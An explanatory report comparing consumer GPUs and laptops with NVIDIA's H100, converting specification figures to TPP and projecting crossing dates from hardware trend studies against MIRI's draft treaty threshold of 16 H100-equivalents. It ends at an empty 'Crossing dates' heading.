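# When Gaming GPUs, Workstations and Laptops Will Match the H100: Projected Dates and What They Depend On

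## What it means for a consumer device to match an H100

The H100 is a computer chip for training and running artificial intelligence models. NVIDIA, the leading designer of such chips, announced it in 2022 and sells it for use in data centers, in servers of up to eight. It is a GPU, or graphics processing unit, which does many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images for video games, but training an AI model also consists mostly of such calculations, so NVIDIA now sells GPUs to both gamers and data centers. Its data-center GPUs have almost no graphics capability left. In the H100 that NVIDIA (2022) described at launch, only two of 66 processing clusters can draw images. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, puts the chip's 2022 price at $34,000.

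The H100 has also become a unit of measurement. Researchers give the size of a computing cluster as the number of H100s needed to do the same arithmetic. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) uses an eight-GPU H100 system as its baseline because the chip is so common in the literature, although it is nearing the end of its product life.

Consumer hardware keeps improving, while the H100's performance is fixed at its 2022 level. At some point a gaming card, a desktop workstation or even a laptop will do as much AI arithmetic as one H100. The date matters for proposals to limit AI development, because some of them would require monitoring of chips equivalent to more than a fixed number of H100s. Almost no private person could exceed that threshold in 2025, but many consumers may later own hardware that does.

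### Reading a specification sheet

A chip's headline number is its peak throughput, the number of arithmetic operations it would complete per second if every circuit did useful work on every tick of the clock. The usual unit is the floating-point operation per second, or FLOP/s, and one TFLOP/s is a trillion of them. Floating-point numbers are the computer's version of scientific notation. Peak figures are calculated rather than measured. The GeForce RTX 5090, NVIDIA's top gaming card, has 21,760 general-purpose cores. Each can do two operations per tick, one multiplication and one addition, and the clock runs at 2.407 billion ticks per second. Multiplying these three numbers gives the 104.8 TFLOP/s in NVIDIA's specification table.

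On that measure the gaming card already beats the H100, which NVIDIA rates at 67 TFLOP/s. But general-purpose figures are a poor guide to AI performance, because AI programs run most of their computation on separate units that NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores. A neural network spends the vast majority of its computation multiplying and adding large grids of numbers, and NVIDIA explains that a Tensor Core handles a small grid in a single instruction instead of one element at a time. The H100 is well ahead on these units, with 989 TFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers against at most 419 for the RTX 5090.

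A Tensor Core's speed depends on how many bits represent each number. FP16 and BF16 use 16 bits, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Shorter formats are less precise, but FP8 needs half the storage of a 16-bit format and doubles the H100's throughput from 989 to 1,979 TFLOP/s. The RTX 5090 supports FP4, but the H100 does not.

NVIDIA's Tensor Cores can skip multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a regular pattern that covers half of the numbers, which makes the chip look twice as fast. Sparse figures assume this pattern is present, while dense figures count every operation. Product pages tend to list the sparse figures. NVIDIA's H100 page lists 1,979 TFLOP/s for FP16, with an asterisk. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page, from a university computing service that runs the chips, explains that the values are half without sparsity, so the dense FP16 figure is about 989 TFLOP/s. The number 989 also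 appears on NVIDIA's page, but as the sparse figure for TF32, a different and slower format.

A chip's speed can also depend on the precision it uses for accumulation. To multiply two grids, a chip multiplies many pairs of numbers and adds the products into a running total. Rounding errors build up in that total, so programmers often keep it in more bits than the inputs. NVIDIA's first Tensor Cores already combined 16-bit inputs with 32-bit totals for training. Data-center chips such as the H100 run at full speed with 32-bit totals, but gaming cards run at half speed. The RTX 5090 reaches 419 dense TFLOP/s in FP16 with 16-bit totals and 209.5 with 32-bit totals.

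These figures leave out memory, which can limit a chip's performance however fast its arithmetic is. Memory capacity, measured in gigabytes, limits how large a model fits on the chip. Memory bandwidth is how many bytes the chip can read from or write to memory per second. The H100 can read up to 3.35 trillion bytes and do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so a program has to perform about 295 operations for each byte it reads to keep the arithmetic units busy.

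| | H100 SXM | H100 PCIe | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose 32-bit, TFLOP/s | 67 | 51 | 104.8 |
| Dense FP16, TFLOP/s | 989 | 757 | 419 (209.5 with 32-bit totals) |
| Dense FP8, TFLOP/s | 1,979 | 1,513 | 838 (419 with 32-bit totals) |
| Dense FP4, TFLOP/s | none | none | 1,676 |
| Memory, GB | 80 | 80 | 32 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 3.35 | 2 | 1.79 |

The two H100 columns differ because NVIDIA sold the chip in more than one form. The SXM version sits on a special server board and can draw up to 700 watts. The PCIe version plugs into an ordinary expansion slot and has fewer active processing units. NVIDIA's datasheet comparing the two lists the PCIe version at about three quarters of the SXM version's speed. From here on, "H100" means the SXM version unless noted otherwise, because the best-known proposal for a monitoring threshold uses it.

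### The 16-H100 line

That proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress toward AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its main limits apply to training runs, measured by the total number of operations they use (FLOP, not FLOP per second). Runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be illegal, those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

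A limit on training is hard to enforce on chips that nobody can see, so the draft requires governments to move every "covered chip cluster" into a declared facility that inspectors can visit. A cluster is covered if its combined computing capacity exceeds 16 H100-equivalents or its memory exceeds 1,280 GB, the total for 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if someone networks them to work on a job together. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify.

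Scher and colleagues give several reasons for drawing the line at 16 H100s, starting with how long training would take. Sixteen H100s working in dense FP8 have a combined peak of about 3.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, but real programs never reach the peak. At 50% utilization, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, the cluster does 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second. Someone who stays just under the line could therefore pass the lower threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about 7.3 days, but would have to keep a secret run going for two years to reach the prohibited size of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that a run of that length would be unprecedented and that someone might notice it.

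Small clusters are hard to detect, which is a reason not to set the threshold much below 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues think that data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect finding clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. Clusters of 16 are therefore already hard to find, and MIRI concedes in its post on thresholds that they probably cannot be monitored reliably. Scher and colleagues still leave open lowering the threshold to 8 if 16 turns out to be too permissive.

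The remaining reason is that very few individuals own as much computing power as sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in mid-2025. The authors write that nobody would cross the threshold by accident just by having a few old gaming consoles around. The same argument appears in nearly the same words in the web version of the draft, which accompanies the 2025 book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies.

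Better consumer hardware would undermine this part of the rationale but leave the rest intact. If gaming cards become four times as fast, many more people will own the equivalent of 16 H100s, but that amount of computing will still reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week. The coalition could not raise the threshold to spare hobbyists without also allowing faster unmonitored training. Progress in algorithms would make this conflict worse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year, and they warn that if this continued, widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor such machines and consider it morally undesirable to try. They give this problem as one reason to restrict AI research as well as chips.

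*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), a paper on spotting secret training runs from a chip's operating data, notes that AI governance proposals generally do not cover consumer hardware, and cites MIRI's work as an example. That seems right as a description of who would be affected today, but the draft's wording is broader. Its definition of an AI chip includes hardware that was not designed for AI but can be effectively repurposed for it. The accompanying notes say there is no bright line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so coverage has to depend on capacity. A room full of gaming PCs would be covered, although a single one is too small to be.

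Such rooms are plausible. In *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, the think tank IAPS judged that Chinese users were likely running small and moderate AI workloads on American-designed consumer GPUs. It cited news reports of workshops that add memory to the cards or reshape them to better suit data centers.

### From an advertised figure to an H100-equivalent

To compare a gaming card with the line, one needs a common currency, and the draft uses Total Processing Performance, or TPP. The formula is

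TPP = 2 × (dense multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the inputs).

The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition in each multiply-accumulate step. The TFLOP/s figures on specification sheets already include both operations, so in practice TPP is dense TFLOP/s times bit length. For the H100 that is 989 × 16 = 15,824, and sixteen H100s have a TPP of 253,184. The draft also gives 15,824 TFLOP/s as the combined speed of 16 H100s, which matches the TPP of one H100 only because the bit length and the number of chips are both 16. Multiplying by bit length prevents a chip's TPP from rising merely because it switches to shorter numbers. The H100 is twice as fast in FP8, but each input is half as long, so its TPP stays practically the same. Epoch AI also uses TPP to calculate performance per dollar across AI chips.

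NVIDIA advertises the RTX 5090 at 3,352 "AI TOPS", or trillions of operations per second, on its product page, *GeForce RTX 5090*.

1. Find out what the number refers to. The specification table shows that 3,352 is the card's FP4 speed with sparsity.
2. Remove the sparsity by halving it, which leaves 1,676 dense TFLOP/s.
3. Multiply by the bit length. FP4 inputs have 4 bits, so the TPP is 6,704.
4. Divide by the H100's 15,824. The card is worth 0.42 of an H100.

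Skipping the middle steps leads to large errors. Comparing the advertised 3,352 directly with the H100's 989 makes a gaming card look as powerful as 3.4 H100s, which is eight times too high. Comparisons between generations of gaming cards have the same problem. The previous flagship, the RTX 4090, is advertised at 1,321, which makes its successor seem two and a half times as fast. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* attributed much of that jump to the switch to FP4, and found a gain of only 27% when both cards run the same format.

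The FP8 and FP16 rows of NVIDIA's table give the same TPP as the FP4 row, 6,704, and so the same result of 0.42, as long as the card keeps its totals in 16 bits. With 32-bit totals, the TPP falls to 3,352 and the card to 0.21 of an H100. The draft's formula counts only the length of the inputs, so 0.42 is the more natural reading of the rule, but 0.21 is closer to what a programmer who needs more precise sums would get. The choice of H100 matters less. Against the slower PCIe version, with a TPP of about 12,100, the same card scores 0.55.

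Each RTX 5090 counts for 6,704, so it takes 38 of them to pass the line of 253,184. The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs* gives a launch price of $1,999, so 38 cards would have cost about $76,000 at list price, not counting the computers to put them in. That is far more than a normal hobby costs, but less than a sixth of the $500,000 on which Scher and colleagues base their argument about individuals.

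The 38 cards would match 16 H100s in TPP, but probably not in practice. They would draw up to 22 kilowatts, nearly twice as much as the H100s, and have 1,216 GB of memory, just short of the draft's separate memory limit. They would also have trouble working together, because the RTX 5090 lacks NVLink, the direct connection between chips that lets H100s exchange data at 900 GB per second. A training run that got 50% utilization out of H100s would probably get less out of gaming cards, and so take longer than the 7.3 days. Scher and colleagues accept this sort of imprecision. They acknowledge that memory and other features matter in training, but hold that operations per second matter more.

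### One device or enough devices

The count of 38 cards shows that "when will consumer hardware reach the line?" has a trivial answer. It already has, for anyone who buys enough of it. How many devices are enough depends on the H100-equivalent of each:

| H100-equivalents per device | Devices needed to exceed 16 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 161 |
| 0.25 | 65 |
| 0.42 (RTX 5090) | 38 |
| 1 | 17 |
| 2 | 9 |

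The crossing date is the date on which the best device of a class equals one H100. It does not depend on a treaty's limit, because from then on any number of these devices matches the same number of H100s. If the coalition lowered the limit from 16 H100s to 8, the crossing date would stay the same, but the number of gaming cards needed to reach the limit today would fall from 38 to 19.

A value of 1 is also the draft's threshold for monitoring chip sales. It asks governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, out of concern that private citizens might assemble a cluster from loose chips. It does not call for registering every such chip, partly on the expectation that few will be unaccounted for once inspectors have catalogued the large clusters. That expectation holds while a chip this powerful is a $30,000 data-center product, but after the crossing date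 for gaming cards, every buyer of a new top-end card would own a loose H100-equivalent.

The starting point for gaming cards is easy to calculate, but for laptops even people who work on the subject have had to guess. Online material for the MIRI book had described chips like the H100 as tens to thousands of times better at AI work than standard computers, meaning consumer CPUs. A reader objected that consumer GPUs were the proper comparison, because their owners would be the first affected by a prohibition and because most of a laptop's computing power is in its GPU. Aaron Scher, the first author of the draft agreement, replied that both comparisons help show how much of a burden a treaty would impose, since banning the best gaming cards would be tolerable while banning laptops would be extremely burdensome or impossible. Scher thought an H100 was probably 3 to 300 times better than most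 consumer laptops at AI tasks, and added that no good citable work covered a wide range of consumer hardware, though some people Scher was mentoring had begun working on it.

In the same reply, Scher said the gap between an H100 and the top consumer GPUs was probably less than 10 times. The conversion supports this, giving a factor of 2.4 for the RTX 5090, or 4.7 with 32-bit totals. The estimates for laptops are much less helpful, because the number needed to exceed the 16-H100 line ranges from 49 to 4,801. That is a factor of about 100, or between six and seven doublings of performance, which would take many years at any plausible rate of progress.

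Later work has not settled the question. The 2026 paper on hidden training ran its tests on nine NVIDIA GPUs, from the 6 GB chip in an RTX 4050 laptop to the H100 and its successors. But it included the consumer models to see whether its detection method worked across different hardware, not to rank them against the H100. The starting ratio for each laptop, gaming card or workstation therefore still has to come from the manufacturer's specifications.

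## The growth rates and the formula that turns them into dates

A device's score only says how far behind the H100 it starts. To get a date, one also has to assume how quickly later devices of the same class will improve. The formula is

crossing date = release date + doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(H100 score ÷ device score)

Both scores are TPP figures, so the H100's is 15,824. Dividing it by the device's score gives the gap. The base-2 logarithm of the gap is the number of doublings needed to close it, so a gap of 2 needs one doubling, a gap of 4 needs two and a gap of 8 needs three. The doubling time is the number of years each doubling takes.

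The formula follows from the assumption that performance grows by the same percentage every year. Suppose the best device of a class scores S when it comes out at time t<sub>0</sub>, and the best score doubles every D years. At a later time t, the best score is S × 2<sup>(t − t<sub>0</sub>)/D</sup>. Setting this equal to the H100's score and solving for t gives the formula. The projection starts from the device's release date because a device gets no faster once it is on sale. Starting from today with a two-year-old card would give a date two years too late.

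An invented example shows how the two inputs work. Three devices come out in January 2025 with different shares of an H100's performance:

| Share of an H100 in January 2025 | Crossing date if performance doubles every 2 years | Crossing date if it doubles every 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| 1/4 | January 2029 | January 2031 |
| 1/16 | January 2033 | January 2037 |

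Halving a device's score delays the date it matches the H100 by one doubling time, whatever the original score. Adding a year to the doubling time delays that date by one year for each doubling the device still needs. The delay is one year for a device at half the H100's score and four years for a device at a sixteenth.

For a device close to the H100, the date depends heavily on how one scores the device. The RTX 5090's score halves if it keeps its totals in 32 bits instead of 16, which moves its date by one doubling time. For a device far behind, the growth rate matters more, and an imprecise starting score can also add many years of uncertainty. Scher's range of 3 to 300 for laptops leaves 13 years of uncertainty, even if laptops double in speed every two years.

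### What the trend studies measured

Researchers usually estimate a growth rate by plotting each chip's performance, on a logarithmic scale, against its release date. Exponential growth looks like a straight line on this plot, so they fit the line that passes closest to the points and read the growth rate from its slope. An annual growth rate g corresponds to a doubling time of ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years.

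Epoch AI finds that the 16-bit performance of machine-learning hardware has grown by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. Its data covers chips from many makers, including NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Huawei. Epoch AI counts a GPU as machine-learning hardware if someone used it to train a notable AI model or if a major cloud provider rents it out for such work.

Performance in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic also doubled every 2.3 years in older data, with a 90% interval of 2.1 to 2.6. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) based that estimate on 47 chips common in AI experiments between 2010 and 2023. The interval comes from bootstrapping, which means redrawing the sample at random many times (here 1,000) to see how much the answer varies. The paper also covered 1,948 other GPUs from 2006 to 2021, most of them never common in AI work. These were slower on average but improved at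 nearly the same rate.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports a much faster rate. It uses specifications for 102 of NVIDIA's data-center GPUs, from the first in 2007 to the B300 in 2025. Across all of them, dense FP16 performance grew by 62.3% a year and doubled every 1.43 years. Across only the best GPU of each year for which the researchers could find a price (18 chips), it grew by 68.7% a year and doubled every 1.32 years.

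The fitted line for the 102 GPUs accounts for 91% of the variation in logarithmic performance. Applying the textbook formula to that figure and the number of chips gives a 90% interval of roughly 1.4 to 1.5 years. This is well below Epoch AI's interval of 2.1 to 2.6 years, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

| Study and sample | Arithmetic | Doubling time in years (interval) |
|---|---|---|
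| Epoch AI, machine-learning hardware | FP16, Tensor Cores as a separate series | 2.3 |
| Epoch AI, 45 machine-learning chips | FP32 | 2.3 (2.1 to 2.6) |
| Epoch AI, 470 GPUs of all kinds | FP32 | 2.31 (2.14 to 2.51) |
| Epoch AI, 57 top GPUs of their month | FP32 | 2.69 (2.40 to 3.30) |
| Epoch AI, 91 GPUs with FP16 figures | FP16 | 2.91 (1.94 to 5.83) |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 102 NVIDIA data-center GPUs | FP16, Tensor Cores included | 1.43 |
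| Del Sozzo and colleagues, best GPU of each year | FP16, Tensor Cores included | 1.32 |

The intervals for the samples of 470, 57 and 91 GPUs are 95% intervals, so they are somewhat wider than 90% intervals on the same data would be.

### Why the rates differ

Much of the difference comes from how each series counts Tensor Cores. Epoch AI's 16-bit series lists the H100 at about 130 TFLOP/s, the speed of its general-purpose cores, and puts its Tensor Core speed of 989 TFLOP/s in a separate series. Del Sozzo and colleagues instead use a single series based on the fastest units available. They use the 32-bit figure for chips from before 2016, which had no hardware support for FP16, then the general-purpose FP16 figure, and from 2017 on the Tensor Core figure. They argue that the two kinds of unit compete for space on the chip, so designers can trade one for the other and only a joint series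 captures the progress.

The joined series has a large jump in the middle. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that FP16 hardware and Tensor Cores together raised performance roughly tenfold. The slowest chip in their data does 0.35 TFLOP/s and the fastest does 2,250, a difference of 12.7 doublings over about 18 years, or one every 1.4 years. Without the tenfold jump, 9.3 doublings remain, or one every 1.9 years.

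Comparing only GPUs with Tensor Cores gives a similar doubling time. Epoch AI's table lists the V100 (June 2017) at about 120 TFLOP/s and the B300 (August 2025) at about 2,500, which is 4.4 doublings in a little over eight years, or again one every 1.9 years. An estimate from two GPUs is crude, but it suggests that even NVIDIA's data-center GPUs would need another change as large as the Tensor Core for their performance to keep doubling every 1.43 years.

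Epoch AI does not fully separate ordinary from Tensor Core performance either. It lists the B200, a 2024 data-center chip, at about 2,200 TFLOP/s in both series. That figure cannot be right for both, and it is 17 times the H100's entry in the ordinary series. Entries like this probably make the 36% trend somewhat steeper than it would be for general-purpose cores alone.

The rest of the difference comes from the choice of chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that Epoch AI gives a lot of weight to hardware that few people use, so they chose one maker and one product class in order to compare similar chips. Epoch AI's table does include some rare chips, such as the Chinese Sunway supercomputer processor. The narrower sample seems better for measuring how fast the industry's standard AI chip has improved, but it is less clear that it is better for gaming cards or laptops.

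### Neither is a consumer trend

Epoch AI's hardware list includes gaming cards such as the RTX 4090, but only those that AI developers or cloud providers took up. The trend therefore reflects what these buyers chose as well as what manufacturers could make. The same problem arose in Epoch AI's study of 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021, where speed doubled every 2.00 years among the 26 models common in machine-learning research and every 2.31 years across the whole sample. Epoch AI suggested that research labs might have been spending more on top GPUs over time, in which case the faster growth would not show that the hardware itself was improving faster.

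Del Sozzo and colleagues left out consumer GPUs because they reasoned that graphics and display features would add noise and that new designs are more likely to appear in expensive products. But rising expense is part of the trend. The launch price of each year's best GPU rose by 22.7% a year, and its power consumption went from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025. A gaming card has to suit a household's budget and wiring, so it cannot match these increases for long. Higher power consumption accounts for only a small part of the performance gain, though, since performance per watt grew by 55.4% a year, nearly as fast as performance itself.

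The general GPU samples are closer to what consumers buy. Besides the 470 GPUs, a study by Baily and colleagues, discussed by Del Sozzo and colleagues, used a database of mobile, desktop, workstation and data-center GPUs. It found that performance grew by 23% a year on average, doubling every 3.3 years. All of these figures are for 32-bit arithmetic without Tensor Cores, which is the wrong kind of arithmetic for this comparison. The crossing date also depends on the best device in a class, and in Epoch AI's study the top GPUs improved more slowly than the whole sample, doubling in performance every 2.69 years.

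IAPS also forecast that data-center GPUs would improve faster than consumer GPUs. It estimated that data-center GPUs would be about three times as fast at training large models in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035, so the ratio would grow about 5% a year. At that rate, consumer GPU performance would double every 2.8 years if data-center performance doubles every 2.3 years, or every 1.6 years if data-center performance doubles every 1.43 years.

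IAPS bases its forecast on simulations. It also argues that the gap could grow for commercial reasons, because GPU makers want businesses to buy the more expensive product, and NVIDIA has already limited the AI performance of some consumer cards. But it warns that the trend could reverse, particularly if consumer GPUs became the only AI hardware that GPU makers could sell to China.

The gap in rated speed between gaming and data-center chips has widened much faster than 5% a year. In Epoch AI's table, the best gaming card of 2018 had about nine tenths of the V100's 16-bit Tensor Core speed, while the RTX 4090 of 2022 had a third of the H100's and the RTX 5090 has less than a fifth of the B200's. These ratios don't refute IAPS's forecast, which was for training speed, because that also depends on memory and the links between chips. But they are reason to doubt that consumer hardware will keep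 up with either data-center growth rate.

Consumer GPUs can catch up with the H100 even if they fall further behind new data-center chips, because the H100's speed is fixed. At a doubling time of 2.3 years, a data-center GPU of 2035 would be about 20 times as fast as one of 2025. A consumer GPU a fifth as fast as the 2035 chip would still be about four times as fast as the 2025 chip.

### The fast, middle and slow rates

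None of these studies settles how quickly gaming cards, workstations or laptops will improve, so it makes sense to calculate each date with more than one doubling time.

| Rate | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to close a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.43 years | 62% | 4.8 years |
| Middle | 2.3 years | 36% | 7.6 years |
| Slow | the class's own recent record | varies | varies |

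The fast rate is what Del Sozzo and colleagues found for all 102 data-center GPUs. Applying it to consumer devices means assuming that they will improve as fast as data-center GPUs have, including the jump from Tensor Cores. That seems unlikely over a long period, but a class of devices can keep up for a generation or two if its makers prioritize AI performance.

The middle rate is Epoch AI's 2.3 years. Its main advantage is that three rather different samples gave almost the same number. These were machine-learning hardware in 16-bit arithmetic, the same kind of hardware in 32-bit arithmetic, and GPUs in general. It is probably the best single guess for a class with a short history, although the 2.69 years for top GPUs suggests it could be slightly fast.

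The slow rate comes from the class itself. Given two of its leading devices from different years,

doubling time = years between the releases ÷ log<sub>2</sub>(newer score ÷ older score)

If the leading device scores 1,000 in one year and its successor scores 1,500 two years later, the doubling time is 2 ÷ 0.585, or 3.4 years. Of the three rates, only this one is based on the right products, but it rests on very little data. It is slow only if the class has lagged behind AI hardware, and if the class has recently had an unusually strong product, it can be faster than the middle rate.

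The choice between the fast and middle rates matters little when the gap is small. A device with half the H100's score catches up in 1.4 years at the fast rate or 2.3 years at the middle rate, while one with a hundredth of the score takes 9.5 or 15.3 years.

### How far to trust a fitted curve

The published intervals, such as 1.4 to 1.5 years, understate the uncertainty because the textbook formula counts each GPU as independent evidence. The 102 GPUs in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data belong to only 12 generations of NVIDIA designs. Many are variants of the same chip, such as the several versions of the K40, and each additional variant adds little information.

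A single consumer class has even less data, since it may include only two or three products. Epoch AI put little trust in a 2019 estimate by Bergal that, as far as it could tell, relied on nine data points. Even Epoch AI's own sample of 91 GPUs with FP16 figures gave an interval of 1.94 to 5.83 years for the doubling time. If a device has a quarter of the H100's score, that interval means its class would match the H100 between 3.9 and 11.7 years after the device's release.

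Launches also come at irregular intervals. NVIDIA's first two data-center generations launched in 2006 and 2010, while Pascal, Volta and Turing launched in 2016, 2017 and 2018. A growth rate calculated from two consecutive products can change a lot if one ships a year late, even though the engineering is the same. In the invented example above, a 50% gain means a doubling time of 3.4 years if the products launch two years apart and 5.1 years if they launch three years apart.

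New number formats cause a different problem because a chip can gain from each of them only once. Epoch AI found that chips with Tensor Cores were on average about 8 times as fast in FP16 as in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and about 13 times as fast with 8-bit integers. It estimated that the gains from such formats equaled three to nine years of normal progress. A trend line fitted across such a jump treats it as steady growth and projects that growth into the future.

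Huang's law, named after NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang, shows how much one-time gains can inflate a growth rate. In the version NVIDIA presented in 2024, AI performance had risen a thousandfold in eight years. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that this compares the P100 of 2016, at 19 TFLOP/s in FP16, with the B200, at 20,000 TFLOP/s in FP4 with sparsity. The implied doubling time is 0.8 years, a pace they call an overestimate because the bit length cannot keep shrinking. Converting both figures to TPP removes the effects of sparsity and shorter number formats. The P100 then scores about 300 and the B200 about 40,000, which is a gain of about 130 times and a doubling time of 1.1 years. That gain still includes the one-time improvement from the introduction of Tensor Cores.

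Even a correct growth rate would not give the exact date, because performance stays flat between launches and then jumps. Suppose the curve reaches the H100's level in the middle of 2028, but the manufacturer releases new cards only in January 2027 and January 2029. If both cards lie on the curve, the first card to match the H100 arrives in January 2029, half a year after the calculated date. With launches every two years, the average delay would be one year. A card that beats the trend could match the H100 early. A calculated date, even one that names a month, therefore indicates only the product generation around that time.

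### Why price trends answer a different question

Many forecasts of computing progress use performance per dollar instead of performance per device. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar for AI chips grew by 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Putting this rate into the crossing-date formula would give a meaningless date, because halving the price of a gaming card doubles its performance per dollar without bringing its performance any closer to an H100's.

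Prices can also rise. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, adjusted for inflation, and is roughly 200 times as fast. That is 7.6 doublings in performance but only 5.2 in performance per dollar.

The 49% also depends on what customers bought, because Epoch AI weights each chip by the money spent on it. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. The average includes chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centers. Epoch AI prices these chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, and consumers can't buy at those prices.

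Consumer hardware has been ahead on performance per dollar for some time. IAPS found that high-end consumer GPUs cost less than a tenth as much as data-center GPUs and deliver about three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. But an RTX 5090 still has less than half the performance of an H100.

Price trends help estimate how many people could afford to pass the 16-H100 line with a collection of smaller devices. Epoch AI studied 470 GPUs and found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. If gaming cards followed that trend, the cost of passing the line would fall from $76,000 with RTX 5090s to below $10,000 about seven years after that card's launch, whether or not any single card had matched an H100 by then.

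## Gaming graphics cards

Gaming cards are the consumer devices closest to the H100 and have the longest record for fitting a trend. NVIDIA has sold GeForce gaming cards with Tensor Cores since 2018. Its architecture paper for the RTX 40 series lists the older flagships and the RTX 4090 in the same terms, and its paper for the RTX 50 series extends the comparison to the RTX 5090.

| Card | On sale | Dense FP16 with 32-bit totals, TFLOP/s | TPP | Share of an H100 | Power, watts | Launch price |
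|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | September 2018 | 56.9 | 1,821 | 0.12 | 260 | $1,199 |
| RTX 3090 | September 2020 | 71.2 | 2,277 | 0.14 | 350 | $1,499 |
| RTX 3090 Ti | March 2022 | 80 | 2,560 | 0.16 | 450 | $1,999 |
| RTX 4090 | October 2022 | 165.2 | 5,285 | 0.33 | 450 | $1,599 |
| RTX 5090 | January 2025 | 209.5 | 6,704 | 0.42 | 575 | $1,999 |

A card's TPP is 32 times its FP16 figure in this table. The 32 is the bit length, 16, multiplied by 2 because the card runs twice as fast when it keeps totals in 16 bits. The RTX 5090 is still the fastest gaming card on sale in December 2026, almost two years after its launch.

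### Where the gains came from

A GPU contains many copies of one processing block, which NVIDIA calls a streaming multiprocessor, or SM. Each SM has its own Tensor Cores. Dividing a card's FP16 speed by its number of SMs and its clock speed gives the work that one SM does per tick of the clock. The answer is the same for all five cards, 1,024 operations with 16-bit totals. For the RTX 5090:

170 SMs × 2.407 billion ticks per second × 1,024 operations = 419 TFLOP/s

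NVIDIA has redesigned the Tensor Cores in every generation since 2018. The redesigns added sparsity and shorter number formats, but they did not raise an SM's TPP at a given clock speed. Raising the flagship's TPP has therefore required more SMs, a faster clock or both.

| Step | Change in SMs | Change in clock speed | Gain in TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti to RTX 3090 | +21% | +4% | +25% |
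| RTX 3090 to RTX 4090 | +56% | +49% | +132% |
| RTX 4090 to RTX 5090 | +33% | −4% | +27% |

The middle step was so large because NVIDIA moved from Samsung's 8-nanometer manufacturing process to a much denser one from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. The RTX 4090's chip is slightly smaller than the RTX 3090's but has 76.3 billion transistors, up from 28.3 billion. NVIDIA called the new architecture the largest generational performance upgrade in its history.

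The RTX 5090 uses the same TSMC process as the RTX 4090, so NVIDIA could not gain from a newer process again. Instead, it made the chip 23% larger and let the card draw 28% more power. TPP per watt stayed at about 11.7. NVIDIA (2025) advertised a doubling of performance for the RTX 50 series, but attributed this partly to DLSS 4, software that uses AI to generate extra frames. These frames make games look smoother but don't increase the card's peak arithmetic speed.

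### Doubling times from the series

The RTX 5090 is the obvious newer card for estimating the slow rate, but the result varies by more than a factor of three depending on which older card it is compared with.

| Older card | Years until the RTX 5090 | RTX 5090's TPP relative to it | Doubling time, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | 6.3 | 3.68 | 3.4 |
| RTX 3090 | 4.35 | 2.94 | 2.8 |
| RTX 3090 Ti | 2.8 | 2.62 | 2.0 |
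| RTX 4090 | 2.3 | 1.27 | 6.7 |

The doubling time is shortest when measured from the RTX 3090 Ti and longest when measured from the RTX 4090, which came out less than seven months later. A period starting with the RTX 3090 Ti includes nearly all of the jump to TSMC's process and little of the wait before it, while one starting with the RTX 4090 leaves out the jump. With so few generations, the result depends mostly on whether the measured period includes the one big jump and, if so, how much of the wait before it.

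The two longer records seem more trustworthy. The record since the RTX 2080 Ti covers three complete generations, two with small gains and one with a large gain, while the record since the RTX 3090 covers one generation of each kind. A line fitted through one flagship per generation, leaving out the RTX 3090 Ti, gives a doubling time of 3.1 years, which is between the doubling times from the two records. All three are longer than the middle rate's doubling time of 2.3 years.

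The 6.7-year doubling time has a recent precedent. The step from the RTX 2080 Ti to the RTX 3090 implied a doubling time of 6.2 years, even though NVIDIA changed manufacturing processes that time too. Two of the last three generations have therefore improved at about this pace. For this pace to hold until a gaming card matches the H100, NVIDIA would have to go several more generations without another jump like the RTX 4090's.

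### Crossing dates

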